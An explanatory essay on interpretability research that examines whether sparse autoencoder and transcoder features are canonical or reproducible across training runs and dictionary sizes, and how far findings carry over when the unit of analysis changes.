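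Kuhn observed that a new theory may fail to explain things that the old one could. Chemists once believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. They thought all metals contained it, and they used this to explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Lavoisier's chemistry, which replaced the phlogiston theory, had no explanation for the resemblance. Physicists supplied one more than a century later, when they attributed the shared properties of metals to mobile electrons.

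The first attribution graphs similarly could not explain induction, which earlier work had explained. This is a mild case of Kuhn's problem, because the July 2025 graphs provided an explanation again and the earlier one remained valid for small models.

### Whether the model determines the units

A change of unit would matter less if each tool were converging on the one set of features that the model uses. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find such a set. They call units canonical if they are unique, complete (none missing) and atomic (impossible to split further).

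"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding features from a larger one, a method called stitching. Adding a feature for a concept the smaller SAE lacks reduces its reconstruction error. If the smaller SAE already represents the concept, the duplicate raises the error, so the new feature has to replace the old one. The experiments used eight SAEs from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. To avoid testing every combination, the researchers sorted features by how closely their directions matched.

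An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 that had no close match in an SAE with 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where that feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, and the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was missing information about the phrase, and the larger one captured some of it.

In the larger SAEs, the problem was instead that some features matched several features of a smaller SAE, as a "French law" feature would match separate features for "French" and "law". To see whether such features could be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's output directions. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of the original 49,152. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting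 with a capital E.

Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. A larger dictionary therefore fills gaps but also adds features that combine others, and no single size seems to give a complete list of atomic features.

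The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomic features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts it finds leave out much of what makes the Einstein feature distinct. A model could also represent Einstein as a single concept whose direction lies near those for scientists and Germany because the concepts often occur together. A meta-SAE could then reconstruct part of the Einstein direction from its neighbours even if the model never builds it from them. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small models and no very large SAEs, and they don't know whether canonical units exist.

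Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness more directly. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching procedure, to pair each feature in one SAE with one in the other. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

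Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Training more SAEs slowly raised the share of features with a match, but with nine SAEs for the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in the other eight.

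Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but many unmatched ones were also clear, so researchers can't discard every feature that appears only once as random noise. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at recognizing text that activates the feature. The feature's partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it, so a researcher with only that SAE would have had no reason to think this feature existed.

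The type of SAE affects how far this applies to Anthropic's work. Paulo and Belrose used mostly TopK SAEs. They found that SAEs with a ReLU and the older sparsity penalty, like Anthropic's in 2023 and 2024, had more features in common. Earlier studies of such SAEs on GPT-2 had found an overlap of more than 90%, though with smaller dictionaries. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were much larger than any they tested.

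CLTs use a different activation function and penalty, so none of these percentages applies to them directly. But predicting a layer's output doesn't remove the problem, since the single-layer transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained from different starting points also had few features in common. Researchers were still studying the question in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* appeared.

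Starting SAEs from the same random values can also make their features agree when they otherwise might not. Paulo and Belrose describe a study by Balagansky and colleagues, who matched features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and found good agreement. They later learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random values, and they think the agreement probably depends on this.

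Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide a model's activations. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. If they are right, no single recipe could have settled the choice of unit for every purpose, either for SAEs in 2023 or for CLTs in 2025.

### What stayed the same

The procedure around the unit was steadier. The four steps that Ameisen and colleagues use to describe reverse engineering fit the 2023 study of a one-layer model as well as their own:

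| Step | October 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose | SAE on the MLP activations | CLT in place of the MLP blocks |
| Describe | Texts that activate a feature and tokens it promotes | The same, plus the features it connects to |
| Connect | Weights from each feature to the logits | Attribution graph |
| Validate | Set a feature to zero and measure the effect on predictions | Reverse a feature and check later features and the output |

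Ameisen and colleagues list eight main decisions in their method. Two concern the unit of analysis: using transcoders and letting features write across layers. The other six cover the graphs, the linear links, pruning, the interface for reading graphs, validation, and the study of weights that hold on every prompt. Outside groups have since used the same approach with per-layer transcoders, which is good evidence that the unit is a replaceable part of the method.

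Much of the training method also stayed the same, including the basic form of the loss and the shuffling of the training data. Ameisen and colleagues report that JumpReLU with the tanh penalty did only modestly better than the alternatives, and they suspect that other combinations would work about as well. Some of the differences between the 2023 and 2025 methods are therefore matters of tuning.

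Between October 2023 and April 2024, the team had a shared standard for changes to SAE training. It generally welcomed a change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the setup without raising the loss. This is how one would expect a stable method to improve. At large dictionary sizes, the 2023 setup had often produced many dead or nearly identical features. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of its features were dead. But a month later, many features in the larger Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were dead, so the improvement did not hold at that scale.

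### Whether findings carry over from one unit to the next

The most informative test would be to train an SAE and a CLT on the same model, then check whether they learn the same features and whether changing matching features has the same effects. None of the comparisons described so far does this. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, for example, trained SAEs and single-layer transcoders on the same MLP blocks, but they measured how interpretable each set of features was, not how many features the two sets shared.

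Such a test would also need a baseline, because two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values can share as little as 30% of their features. The same overlap between an SAE and a CLT would therefore not show that the CLT had discarded most of what the SAE found. Researchers would first have to measure how many features separate runs of each method share, and only a further drop in overlap would be due to the change from SAEs to CLTs.

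Addition provides the best indirect evidence, because researchers can see exactly which sums activate each component. Nikankin and colleagues had sorted neurons into those that respond to the numbers being added and those that respond to the result. Ameisen and colleagues found both kinds among their CLT features. Some of their features also responded across all 10,000 sums in patterns similar to those of neurons in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study. The three teams used different methods, so the shared findings are unlikely to be artifacts of any one method.

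The methods agree on what the components do, but there is less reason to trust exactly how each one divides up the work. Ameisen and colleagues say their CLT features may not be the simplest way to split up addition. They suspect that some of the less important features, which respond in a roughly regular pattern, are side effects of how the model represents numbers.

How well a finding survives therefore depends on how researchers state it. If they change a direction in the original model and the output changes, that result stands whichever dictionary supplied the direction. For example, a CLT could not overturn the finding that one such change made Claude 3 Sonnet start to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A claim that the model represents a concept, such as a planned rhyme, is a little less secure, but researchers can look for the same concept with another tool.

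Inventories of features are much less secure. The number of features for San Francisco, for example, depended on the size of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The team adopted cross-layer transcoders to find the route from one concept to the next, but claims about that route are also at risk, because per-layer transcoders can give a different one for the same prompt.
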